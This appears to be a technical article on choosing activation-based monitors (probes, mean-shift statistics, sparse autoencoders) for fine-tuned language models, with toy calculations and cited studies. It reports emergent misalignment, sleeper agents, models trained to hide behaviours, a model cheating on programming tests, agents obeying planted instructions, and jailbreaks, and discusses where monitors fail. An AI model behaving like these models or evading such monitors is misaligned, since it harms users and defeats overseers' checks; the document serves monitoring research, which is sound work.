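# Choosing between probes, representation statistics and sparse autoencoders for monitoring fine-tuned language models

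## What fine-tuning changes and what the three methods measure

Activation monitoring means reading the numbers that a language model computes while it processes text, and using them to detect a property of the text or of the model. It supplements checks on the model's output, which may look normal even when something inside the model has changed. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower dataset, complicates monitoring because it changes the numbers a monitor reads.

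Three families of tools read a model's activations. Supervised probes are small classifiers trained on labelled examples. Representation statistics summarise a set of activations, or the difference between two sets. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break an activation into a few components drawn from a large learned set. A common recommendation is to use probes and statistics by default and to keep sparse autoencoders for unexpected changes, or for models on which someone has already tested the autoencoder.

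### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add to the vector and leave the earlier content in the sum. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

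h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

where h_ℓ is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ. The running sum is the residual stream. At any layer it equals the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier components have added, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. An activation, in what follows, is the residual-stream vector at one layer for one token.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a changed weight in layer 5 can alter the activations at layer 20 even if layer 20's own weights stay the same. A monitor that reads a single layer can therefore be affected by changes in any layer below it. It also needs a rule for combining information across the tokens in a message. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested four rules: the average over tokens, the maximum, the last token alone,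 and a weighted sum.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and what they can change

Full fine-tuning continues to train all of the model's weights. A typical dataset pairs questions in plain English with the database commands that answer them, and training raises the probability of the correct command given the question. The developer intends the model to reply with a command, so some difference in the activations is expected.

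Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It leaves an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction made of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output for an input x becomes

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Anyone who keeps B and A can later subtract the correction to recover the original, which is convenient for a monitor that compares the two versions. Low rank restricts the form of the weight change but doesn't limit how far the activations move.

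Some changes are unintended. One is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious replies to unrelated prompts, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) puts the rate of misaligned responses in that first report at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for an open Qwen coding model. Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance.

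Emergent misalignment differs from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to comply with a harmful request. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that it mainly produces harmful answers to harmless questions and leaves responses to harmful requests largely unchanged. In their first runs, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model against a second round of bad data. Most of that effect disappeared once they matched the length of the good and bad answers. Their experiments show that surface features of the data can mislead an evaluation, but they used one 14-billion-parameter model and mostly one dataset, so they don't establish how common the problem is.

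It is unclear whether LoRA and full fine-tuning change activations in the same way. Drake and Eberstadt trained a general-purpose Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code. After low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of its responses were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, and the two methods moved the activations in opposite directions along an axis associated with misaligned replies. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports close agreement instead. On four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the movements under the two methods had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 in every dangerous run on held-out data (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

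The data may explain the difference. In their dangerous runs, Nghiem and colleagues used risky advice written in prose, while the insecure code carried no sign of harm in its text. Drake and Eberstadt themselves saw broad misalignment after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Nghiem and colleagues also compared movements along only seven chosen directions, where high agreement is more likely than across thousands. Either way, a monitor tested only on LoRA versions needs to be tested again before it is used on a fully fine-tuned model.

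### One toy dataset, three readings

This example uses a model whose activations hold two numbers instead of thousands. A developer runs four prompts through it before and after fine-tuning, two harmless requests (A and B) and two harmful ones (C and D). The labels describe the prompts, so fine-tuning doesn't change them. The table gives the activations, a probe's scores, and the outputs of a sparse autoencoder with three units.

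| Prompt | Activation before | Activation after | Probe score before | Probe score after | Latents before | Latents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmless | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | −1 | −2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B, harmless | (3, 0) | (−1, 3) | −1 | 2 | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 1) |
| C, harmful | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| D, harmful | (3, 2) | (−1, 4) | 1 | 3 | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 4, 1) |

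**The linear probe.** A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and adds a constant:

s(x) = w·x + b

The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers, because they take a reading at each layer without influencing the model. Training finds the w and b that best predict the labels. A simpler method sets w to the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones. In the toy data, the activations before fine-tuning average (2, 2) for harmful prompts and (2, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (0, 2), which scales to w = (0, 1), and b = −1 makes the score zero halfway between the two means.

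This probe makes no mistakes before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the unchanged probe gives harmless prompt B a score of 2 and raises a false alarm. This loss of accuracy in a frozen probe is called staleness.

A probe needs little more than labelled examples and the activations that the model computes anyway. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) identifies this reuse of activations as the appeal of probes, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how they went from a diagnostic technique to a safety monitor. Alain and Bengio point out that a network adds no information about its input as it passes that input forward; it only rearranges the existing information into a more usable form. A successful probe therefore shows that a linear formula can recover the property at that layer, but not whether the model uses the property when it answers.

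The simplest representation statistic for comparing two versions of a model is the mean shift, which is the difference between their average activations on the same prompts.

Δ = mean(after) − mean(before)

In the toy data the mean goes from (2, 1) to (0, 2), so Δ = (−2, 1), with a length of about 2.24. Calculating Δ requires no labels, but it does require a reference model, here the version before fine-tuning, and a fixed set of prompts. Because Δ is an average, it doesn't show that C did not move while B moved by 5. Its length also doesn't show whether the change was wanted, since training a model to write database queries would shift the mean too.

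Other statistics judge a single activation against stored reference data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation x lies from the reference mean μ, after allowing for how widely the reference data spread in each direction, which the covariance matrix Σ records:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The four original activations have a variance of 1 in each coordinate and no correlation, so here the formula reduces to ordinary distance from (2, 1). All four start at a distance of 1.41. After fine-tuning, the distances are 2.24 for A, 3.61 for B, 1.41 for C and 4.24 for D. Harmless B is now far from the reference data, and harmful C is no farther than before. The distance measures how unusual an activation is, so an alarm based on it will flag harmless activations that are unusual and miss harmful ones that are typical.

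**The sparse autoencoder.** A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of latents, most of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those few active latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z holds the latents, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and b_pre and b_enc are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

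L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which penalises using many of them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training uses no labels, so a researcher has to find out afterwards what a latent stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

The toy dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The constants are zero and the encoder uses the same three directions. The dictionary rebuilds all four original activations exactly. For D before fine-tuning, the active latents are 3 and 2, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The third latent was inactive on every prompt before fine-tuning but becomes active on B and D afterwards, and an analyst would want to know what it responds to. Activation A has moved to (1, −1). No direction in the dictionary points downwards, so A is rebuilt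 as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. Because a dictionary learned from the original model can fail in this way on a fine-tuned one, it needs to be tested separately on the fine-tuned model.

The penalty also pulls every active latent towards zero. For example, when a single latent of unit length must rebuild the value 3, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is 3 − λ/2, or 2.95 with λ = 0.1. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, a variant that keeps the k largest latents, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. Of the three methods, only sparse autoencoders need a trained dictionary. The one Gao and colleagues built for GPT-4 had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Even so, when they fed the rebuilt activations back into GPT-4, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

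The measured size of a change also depends on whether one compares raw activations or dictionary latents. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusals and tool use. After 2,000 inference examples, the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models was 0.960 for late-layer activations but 0.557 for their latents in a dictionary trained on the original model. Chopra interprets the gap as evidence that fine-tuning rewrote the model's representations in ways the raw comparison hides. Part of the gap could arise because the old dictionary fits the new activations poorly, and the evidence comes from only this model.

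### Where the families overlap

Because the probe is linear, the average change in its score between two versions of the model equals w·Δ, the mean shift projected onto the probe's direction. This average is therefore both a representation statistic and a supervised measurement. In the toy data, the scores change by −1, 3, 0 and 2, which average to 1, and w·Δ = (0, 1)·(−2, 1) = 1.

Nghiem and colleagues built their monitor on this combination. For each of seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, they ran the original model under instructions that expressed the trait and under instructions that contradicted it, and took the difference between the mean activations as the trait's direction. At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), they averaged the activations on 115 neutral prompts and projected the shift from the original model onto the seven directions. They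 then fitted another model to predict the measured rate of misaligned answers from the seven resulting numbers. This monitor requires more than a simple statistic would, because it needs a reference model, contrasting instructions that act as labels, and earlier fine-tuning runs with known outcomes.

Sparse autoencoders can also be combined with probes and representation statistics. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained linear probes on selected latents, which requires both labels and a dictionary. Wang and colleagues averaged each latent before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by increase, which amounts to a mean shift in the dictionary's coordinates. In the toy data, the latent averages change from (2, 1, 0) to (0.5, 2.25, 0.5), so the second latent would rank highest, followed by the third.

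### Measuring detection

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches, or one minus the false negative rate. All three depend on the threshold. With the threshold at zero, the frozen toy probe flags one of the two harmless prompts and both harmful ones after fine-tuning, which gives a false positive rate of 50% and a recall of 100%.

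AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½P(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of a harmful case, and S⁻ is the score of a harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Before fine-tuning, the toy probe ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. After fine-tuning, B outscores C, so the probe ranks only three pairs correctly and its AUROC falls to 0.75.

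Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer to how an operator would use a monitor. The operator decides how many false alarms are tolerable, sets the threshold to match, and counts the harmful cases that score above it. If the operator in the toy example tolerates no false alarms, the threshold must rise to 2, only D scores above it, and recall falls to 50%. Tyagi and Heimersheim report recall at a 1% false positive rate, which takes at least 100 harmless test cases to measure.

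A monitor can have a high AUROC and very poor recall, because AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, while recall at a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases that score highest. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor meant to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in the data it was reading. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. This recall estimate is rough, because the test set fell two cases short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand.

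## Defining what the monitor must detect and how often it may err

Before choosing a method, an operator has to decide whether the target is known in advance, whether an alarm refers to a request, a conversation or a whole model, and how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. The available labels and access then rule out some methods.

### Known and unknown targets

A target is known if the operator can describe it before looking at the model, as with requests for help with a cyberattack. "Anything else that changed during fine-tuning" is an unknown target. Even a known target needs a precise definition. A monitor for instructions planted in an AI agent's data could detect the instructions or predict whether the agent will follow them, and the two tasks need different labels.

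Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't name the concept beforehand, even if it turns out to be familiar. Surprise is familiar, for example, but a researcher may not know in advance that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

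Their evidence comes from comparing published negative and positive results. In the negative results, researchers named a concept first and then used an autoencoder to detect it, to steer a model towards it or to remove a model's knowledge of it. Two large evaluations found that simpler methods did better at detection. In the positive results, researchers used the technique to find concepts they had not named in advance. One project trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an autoencoder, and human raters found them more helpful. Another project used a closely related technique to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. A unit for "rabbit" was active once the first line ended in "grab it", which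 suggested that the model had planned its rhyme before starting the second line.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the pattern. First, an autoencoder only approximates the original activation, so its latents contain less information for a detector to use. In the toy example, no probe on the latents could recover the −1 that the dictionary failed to rebuild. This reason isn't decisive, because a rearranged representation may be easier for a small classifier to use even if some information is missing. Second, errors matter less in discovery. A researcher who finds a promising latent can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the autoencoder. In a detector, an unreliable latent causes missed cases and false alarms.

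Peng and colleagues acknowledge some limits to their position. They don't rule out autoencoders for known concepts, and they accept that someone who cares mainly about known concepts could reasonably give autoencoders less attention. Another limit is that neither of their two main positive examples involves checking a fine-tuned model for unwanted changes.

Two other studies come closer to that task, and their results are less favourable. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of finding unknown differences between model versions from their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. The first uses a language model to describe the differences and group them. The second runs the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for latents that are active more often on one version's answers. The two methods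 were about equally accurate on new prompts. Both detected harmful advice from a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, but only the language-model method identified that the Qwen model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Because the autoencoder was applied only to the text of the answers, this experiment doesn't test an autoencoder on the fine-tuned model's own activations.

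Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did use internal activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to admit to. An AI investigator then had 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second model to write many passages for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave "little benefit on any target model type". One notable exception was a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, where they raised successes from 1 to 8 out of 16. Three other tools reached 14 or 15 on the same model.

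The autoencoder tool in this study listed the strongest latents on 50 generic prompts, using a publicly released dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. Comparing latents before and after fine-tuning might work better, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test that. They also found that the investigator sometimes had good evidence and still missed the answer. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the tool produced latents about competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and did not find the cheating.

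An operator who doesn't know what the monitor should detect has reason to consider a sparse autoencoder, but should first compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. If either method reveals a suspicious concept, the operator can collect labels and train a probe for it.

### The unit of judgement

A probe can score every token, so the operator has to decide how much text one alarm covers. The monitor in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* evaluates a user's input. Anthropic's system, described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, evaluates the model's reply together with the request, because a harmful reply can look harmless in isolation. OpenAI notes that signs of risk in ChatGPT conversations can be "spread across messages", which favours evaluating the conversation as a whole.

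How rare the target is depends on the unit counted, such as users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also says such rare conversations are difficult to detect and measure.

It changes the false positive rate too. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless request with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a conversation of n requests is

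1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao calculates that if each request has a 5% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, 22.6% of five-request conversations and 40.1% of ten-request conversations will have at least one. The rate for ten requests could be as low as 5% if the errors always occur together, or as high as 50% if they never do. Testing individual requests can't show which rate applies, so the operator has to test whole conversations. To keep false alarms to 1% of ten-request conversations, the rate per request would have to be about 0.1% if errors are independent.

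When the decision is whether to release a fine-tuned model, each model is one test case, so test cases are scarce. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent rate the risk of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned models, auditing each 20 times. The agent detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate, which is one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models. With no false alarms allowed, detection with the same tools fell to 6.2%. Because those 100 audits covered only five models, they are better evidence of the agent's consistency than of how it would rate other harmless models.

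A similar problem arises with monitors that evaluate checkpoints, such as the one Nghiem and colleagues built. Successive checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so ten checkpoints from one run provide less evidence than one checkpoint from each of ten runs.

### Labels, reference models and access

All three families of tools need the model's activations. A probe also needs labels, the mean shift needs a reference model, and a sparse autoencoder needs a dictionary. An operator who can reach a model only through a provider's interface usually sees just its answers, and has to compare those from before and after fine-tuning. The main limitation of this approach is that it can miss what the model doesn't say. Kempf and colleagues tried two such methods on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume its user was female. Neither found the assumption, because the model never stated it in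 response to their prompts. They suggest that internal access might have revealed it.

Access to a model's internals doesn't always help. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that use this access. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given a stronger form of training against confessing, the same tools did 3.5 percentage points worse than ordinary chat.

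The fine-tuning data can be more informative than either model. In experiments by Egler and colleagues, an agent that could only question the two models had an AUROC of 0.563, while one that could only read the training data reached 0.849. Giving the agent every tool lowered the AUROC to 0.811 but raised detection at a 1% false positive rate from 23.1% to 56.2%. An operator who chose between the last two set-ups by AUROC would have picked the one that caught fewer harmful models at that false positive rate.

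### Base rates and false alarms

When the target is rare, even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

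800 / (800 + 9,990) ≈ 7.4%

so about 13 of every 14 alarms are false. In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of cases that are harmful (the base rate), r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.1% in this example. Lowering the false positive rate has a much larger effect:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
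|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44.5% |
| 0.01% | 800 | 100 | 88.9% |

The table assumes recall stays at 80%, though in practice a stricter threshold would lower it. A 1% false positive rate would give a precision of only 0.8% at a base rate of 0.01%, which is OpenAI's estimate for messages.

Whether 7.4% is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. It would be far too low if each alarm blocked a user, but it may be fine if each alarm only triggers a second check. Cunningham and colleagues use a first stage that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, so more false alarms are acceptable at that stage. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic (500 exchanges per million), compared with 0.38% (3,800 per million) for its predecessor. These counts include any correct flags, so they are upper limits on the number of false alarms.

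The Gemini monitor has two thresholds. It clears requests that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a larger language model. When the developers set the threshold for a probe working alone, they used separate validation data and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

### How many harmless test cases a low rate needs

A monitor that raises no alarms in testing may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no alarms in n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

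p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100 harmless cases and no alarms, the operator can claim only that the false alarm rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These numbers assume no alarms, and a single false alarm raises the requirement for 0.1% to about 4,700 cases.

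The cases must also resemble real use and be independent, so three thousand rewordings of 50 requests would not be enough. The Gemini team tested its probes on several kinds of harmless data, including ordinary traffic unrelated to cyberattacks, very long inputs, and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that are difficult to tell from attacks. An operator who reports only a combined rate could overlook a group of users whose legitimate requests repeatedly set off the monitor.

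### An audit of alarm policies

Gao's audit, which produced the monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 and no detections, examined the step from a probe's scores to a usable alarm. The four tasks were to recognise high-stakes requests and to predict whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would carry out planted instructions, and whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task. For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used the visible text and related information, one that used activations, and one that used both.

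Gao used separate harmless cases to set thresholds for false positive limits of 5% and 10%. Each threshold was one of the highest harmless scores, chosen so that the true false positive rate would stay below the limit with 95% confidence. For the 5% limit, the threshold could be the twelfth-highest of 372 scores but had to be the highest of 69. Setting any threshold this way requires at least 59 harmless cases for the 5% limit and 29 for the 10% limit. Gao also required recall of at least 80% at both limits.

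The table gives the results for the combined monitors.

| Task | Harmless cases used to set thresholds | AUROC | Recall at 5% limit | Recall at 10% limit | Actual false positive rate at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Browser-task failures | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

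None of the monitors met the recall requirement. The browser task had too few harmless cases to set a threshold, despite its AUROC of 0.871. For high-stakes requests and refusals, the thresholds kept false alarms within the intended rate, but too many harmful cases scored below them. On planted instructions, the threshold meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate produced twice that rate. The activation monitor's rate was nearly as high, at 18.7%. Gao calculated that the probability of a rate at least that high was about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

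Adding activations to the text-based monitor improved detection on two of the tasks. At the 5% limit, recall rose by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests and by 11 for refusals. On planted instructions at the 10% limit, the combined monitor caught the same harmful cases as the text-based monitor alone.

In another experiment on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to perform well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is an example of a monitor becoming more useful at a given limit while its AUROC falls. It is not enough to recommend the training method, because Gao had already seen the test results when running the experiment, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced recall.

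Part of the gap between an AUROC of 0.922 and zero detections may come from a change of unit. Gao calculated the AUROC over individual attempts by the agent, but counted detections over cases that each grouped ten attempts.

The audit doesn't show how often activation monitors fail in general. Gao analysed the first two tasks after seeing earlier results on the same benchmarks, and the other two had fewer test cases than the plan required. None of the tasks involved updating the model after training the monitor. Gao did not measure the burden of reviewing alarms or blocking users, and set the 80% recall requirement as a project rule. An operator who can easily review alarms and has a serious harm to prevent might reasonably accept the refusal monitor's 78.2%.

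## Building a supervised probe for a known behaviour

After defining the target behaviour and a tolerable false-alarm rate, an operator can start building a probe. The operator collects contrasting examples, chooses a layer and token positions, pools over tokens, fits a classifier, sets a threshold on separate data, and tests the probe on inputs unlike the training data.

Two early results drew attention to probes as safety monitors. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple probes could catch sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used linear probes to detect strategic deception. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes the deception result as reliable across diverse datasets, but also cites older truthfulness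 probes that failed simple tests of generalisation. Researchers have since tested probes on a wider range of inputs, with mixed results.

### Collecting contrasting examples

A probe can separate its training examples by any difference between the two classes, including ones that don't matter to the operator. If every harmful example is a question and every harmless one is a command, a probe that detects questions will score perfectly. The classes should therefore match in topic, length, format and vocabulary as far as possible.

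McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, but the results relied too much on particular words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations and write requests for each in various tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each request, and its own confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded requests with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. Finally, they used a classifier based only on words to find and remove examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" and "trivial".

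Some giveaways remained. The finished probe rated a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and the rating changed when the researchers deleted "emergency".

The labels also have to match the behaviour. For example, a false answer may reflect ignorance rather than dishonesty. To separate the two, Tyagi and Heimersheim used a benchmark in which a model first answers a neutral question and then comes under pressure to give a false answer. They kept only the questions the model had answered correctly at first.

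Positive examples are often scarce, while harmless ones are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on 1 to 10 spam emails, with either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750. For their five best probes, the extra ordinary emails raised AUROC by 0.045 on average, and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 9.3 percentage points. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the gain in AUROC disappeared. When there were only 1 to 10 spam emails, the extra ordinary emails also lowered recall on spam text messages, a different kind of input, by 3.1 points.

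Doubling the number of positive examples by adding spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 this way made the probes worse, perhaps because they began to fit the style of the generated text. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so a subtle behaviour will probably need more examples.

### Choosing the layer and token positions

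The best layer depends on the target and the model. In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 for high-stakes requests by cross-validation, while Tyagi and Heimersheim used layer 50 for honesty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind) uses a layer halfway through the model.

An operator can train a probe at every layer and compare them, but shouldn't choose the layer by its score on the final test set. With m positive and n negative test cases, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

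√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

which is 0.041 for 100 cases of each kind. If 80 layers all held no information and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 0.60 on average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it wouldn't be zero.

*Why2Speak* (2026) describes nested cross-validation as a way to avoid this. The researcher sets aside one part of the data, divides the rest into training and validation parts, and uses only those to choose the layer. The researcher then scores that layer's probe on the part set aside, repeats the process with a different part set aside each time, and averages the scores.

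McKenzie and colleagues found that probes on the last token did consistently poorly at detecting high-stakes requests, even though attention can bring information there from the whole message. One alternative is to append a question about the target, such as whether the message asks for harmful biological information, and read the activation at the end of that question. This requires the model to process extra text.

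### Pooling over tokens

Averaging the scores of all the tokens works well when evidence is spread through the text, but it can hide a short harmful passage in a long message. Suppose such a passage has 50 tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores −1. In a message of 200 tokens the mean is

(50 × 4 − 150 × 1) / 200 = 0.25

which is above a threshold of zero. In a message of 100,000 tokens, the mean is about −1, and the monitor misses the passage.

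The maximum score is 4 in both messages, but using the maximum can produce false alarms on long harmless messages. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a harmless message of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of raising an alarm. A compromise is to average the scores over short stretches and take the highest average. A single stray token then has less effect, but several suspicious tokens close together still stand out.

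Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared several of these options in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They wanted to detect jailbreaks aimed at biological weapons without running a separate classifier on every prompt. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and tested them against classifiers built from smaller models in the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The harmful test set contained about 4,000 prompts derived from dangerous biological questions and 2,500 written by people attacking an earlier system.

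One of their probes used an exponential moving average, which updates a running score at each token t:

EMA_t = αs_t + (1 − α)EMA_{t−1}

Here s_t is the token's score, between 0 and 1, and α was 0.5. After a run of zeros, one token with a score of 1 raises the average to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875. The final score is the highest value the average reaches.

The researchers plotted recall against the logarithm of the false positive rate, from 0.1% to 10%, and measured the area under the curve. This gives more weight to low false positive rates than AUROC does. By this measure, the moving-average probe and a probe with an appended question scored between classifiers 2% and 9% the size of the main model. The plain mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which was 0.6% of the main model's size, so the often-quoted match with a 2% classifier depends on the pooling method.

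Retraining the main model's final layer as a classifier worked about as well as using a separate model a quarter of the main model's size. An operator could consider retraining the final layer if a linear probe is not accurate enough.

The people who wrote the attack prompts were not trying to evade these probes, and the researchers did not test the probes against anyone who was. A probe that is accurate on ordinary data may still miss a model or user under pressure to avoid detection.

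Averaging over the whole text can still be the right choice. McKenzie and colleagues found that their most accurate probes used every token, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on its whole context.

### Fitting the classifier

The simplest linear probe uses the difference between the two class means as its direction, as in the toy example. This gives no special treatment to coordinates that vary a lot within each class. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for that by using the covariance matrix Σ, here measured within the classes:

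w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the positive and negative activations. Suppose the means differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and the variances are 4 and 1. The difference of means gives both coordinates a weight of 1, while linear discriminant analysis gives weights of 0.25 and 1. If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, the correction raises AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79.

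The correction requires estimating Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries when each activation has 4,096 numbers. With only a few dozen examples, that estimate will be poor, and the plain difference of means may work better.

Logistic regression learns the weights directly. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and minimises

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

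where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The first term penalises confident mistakes. The second is regularisation, which penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength.

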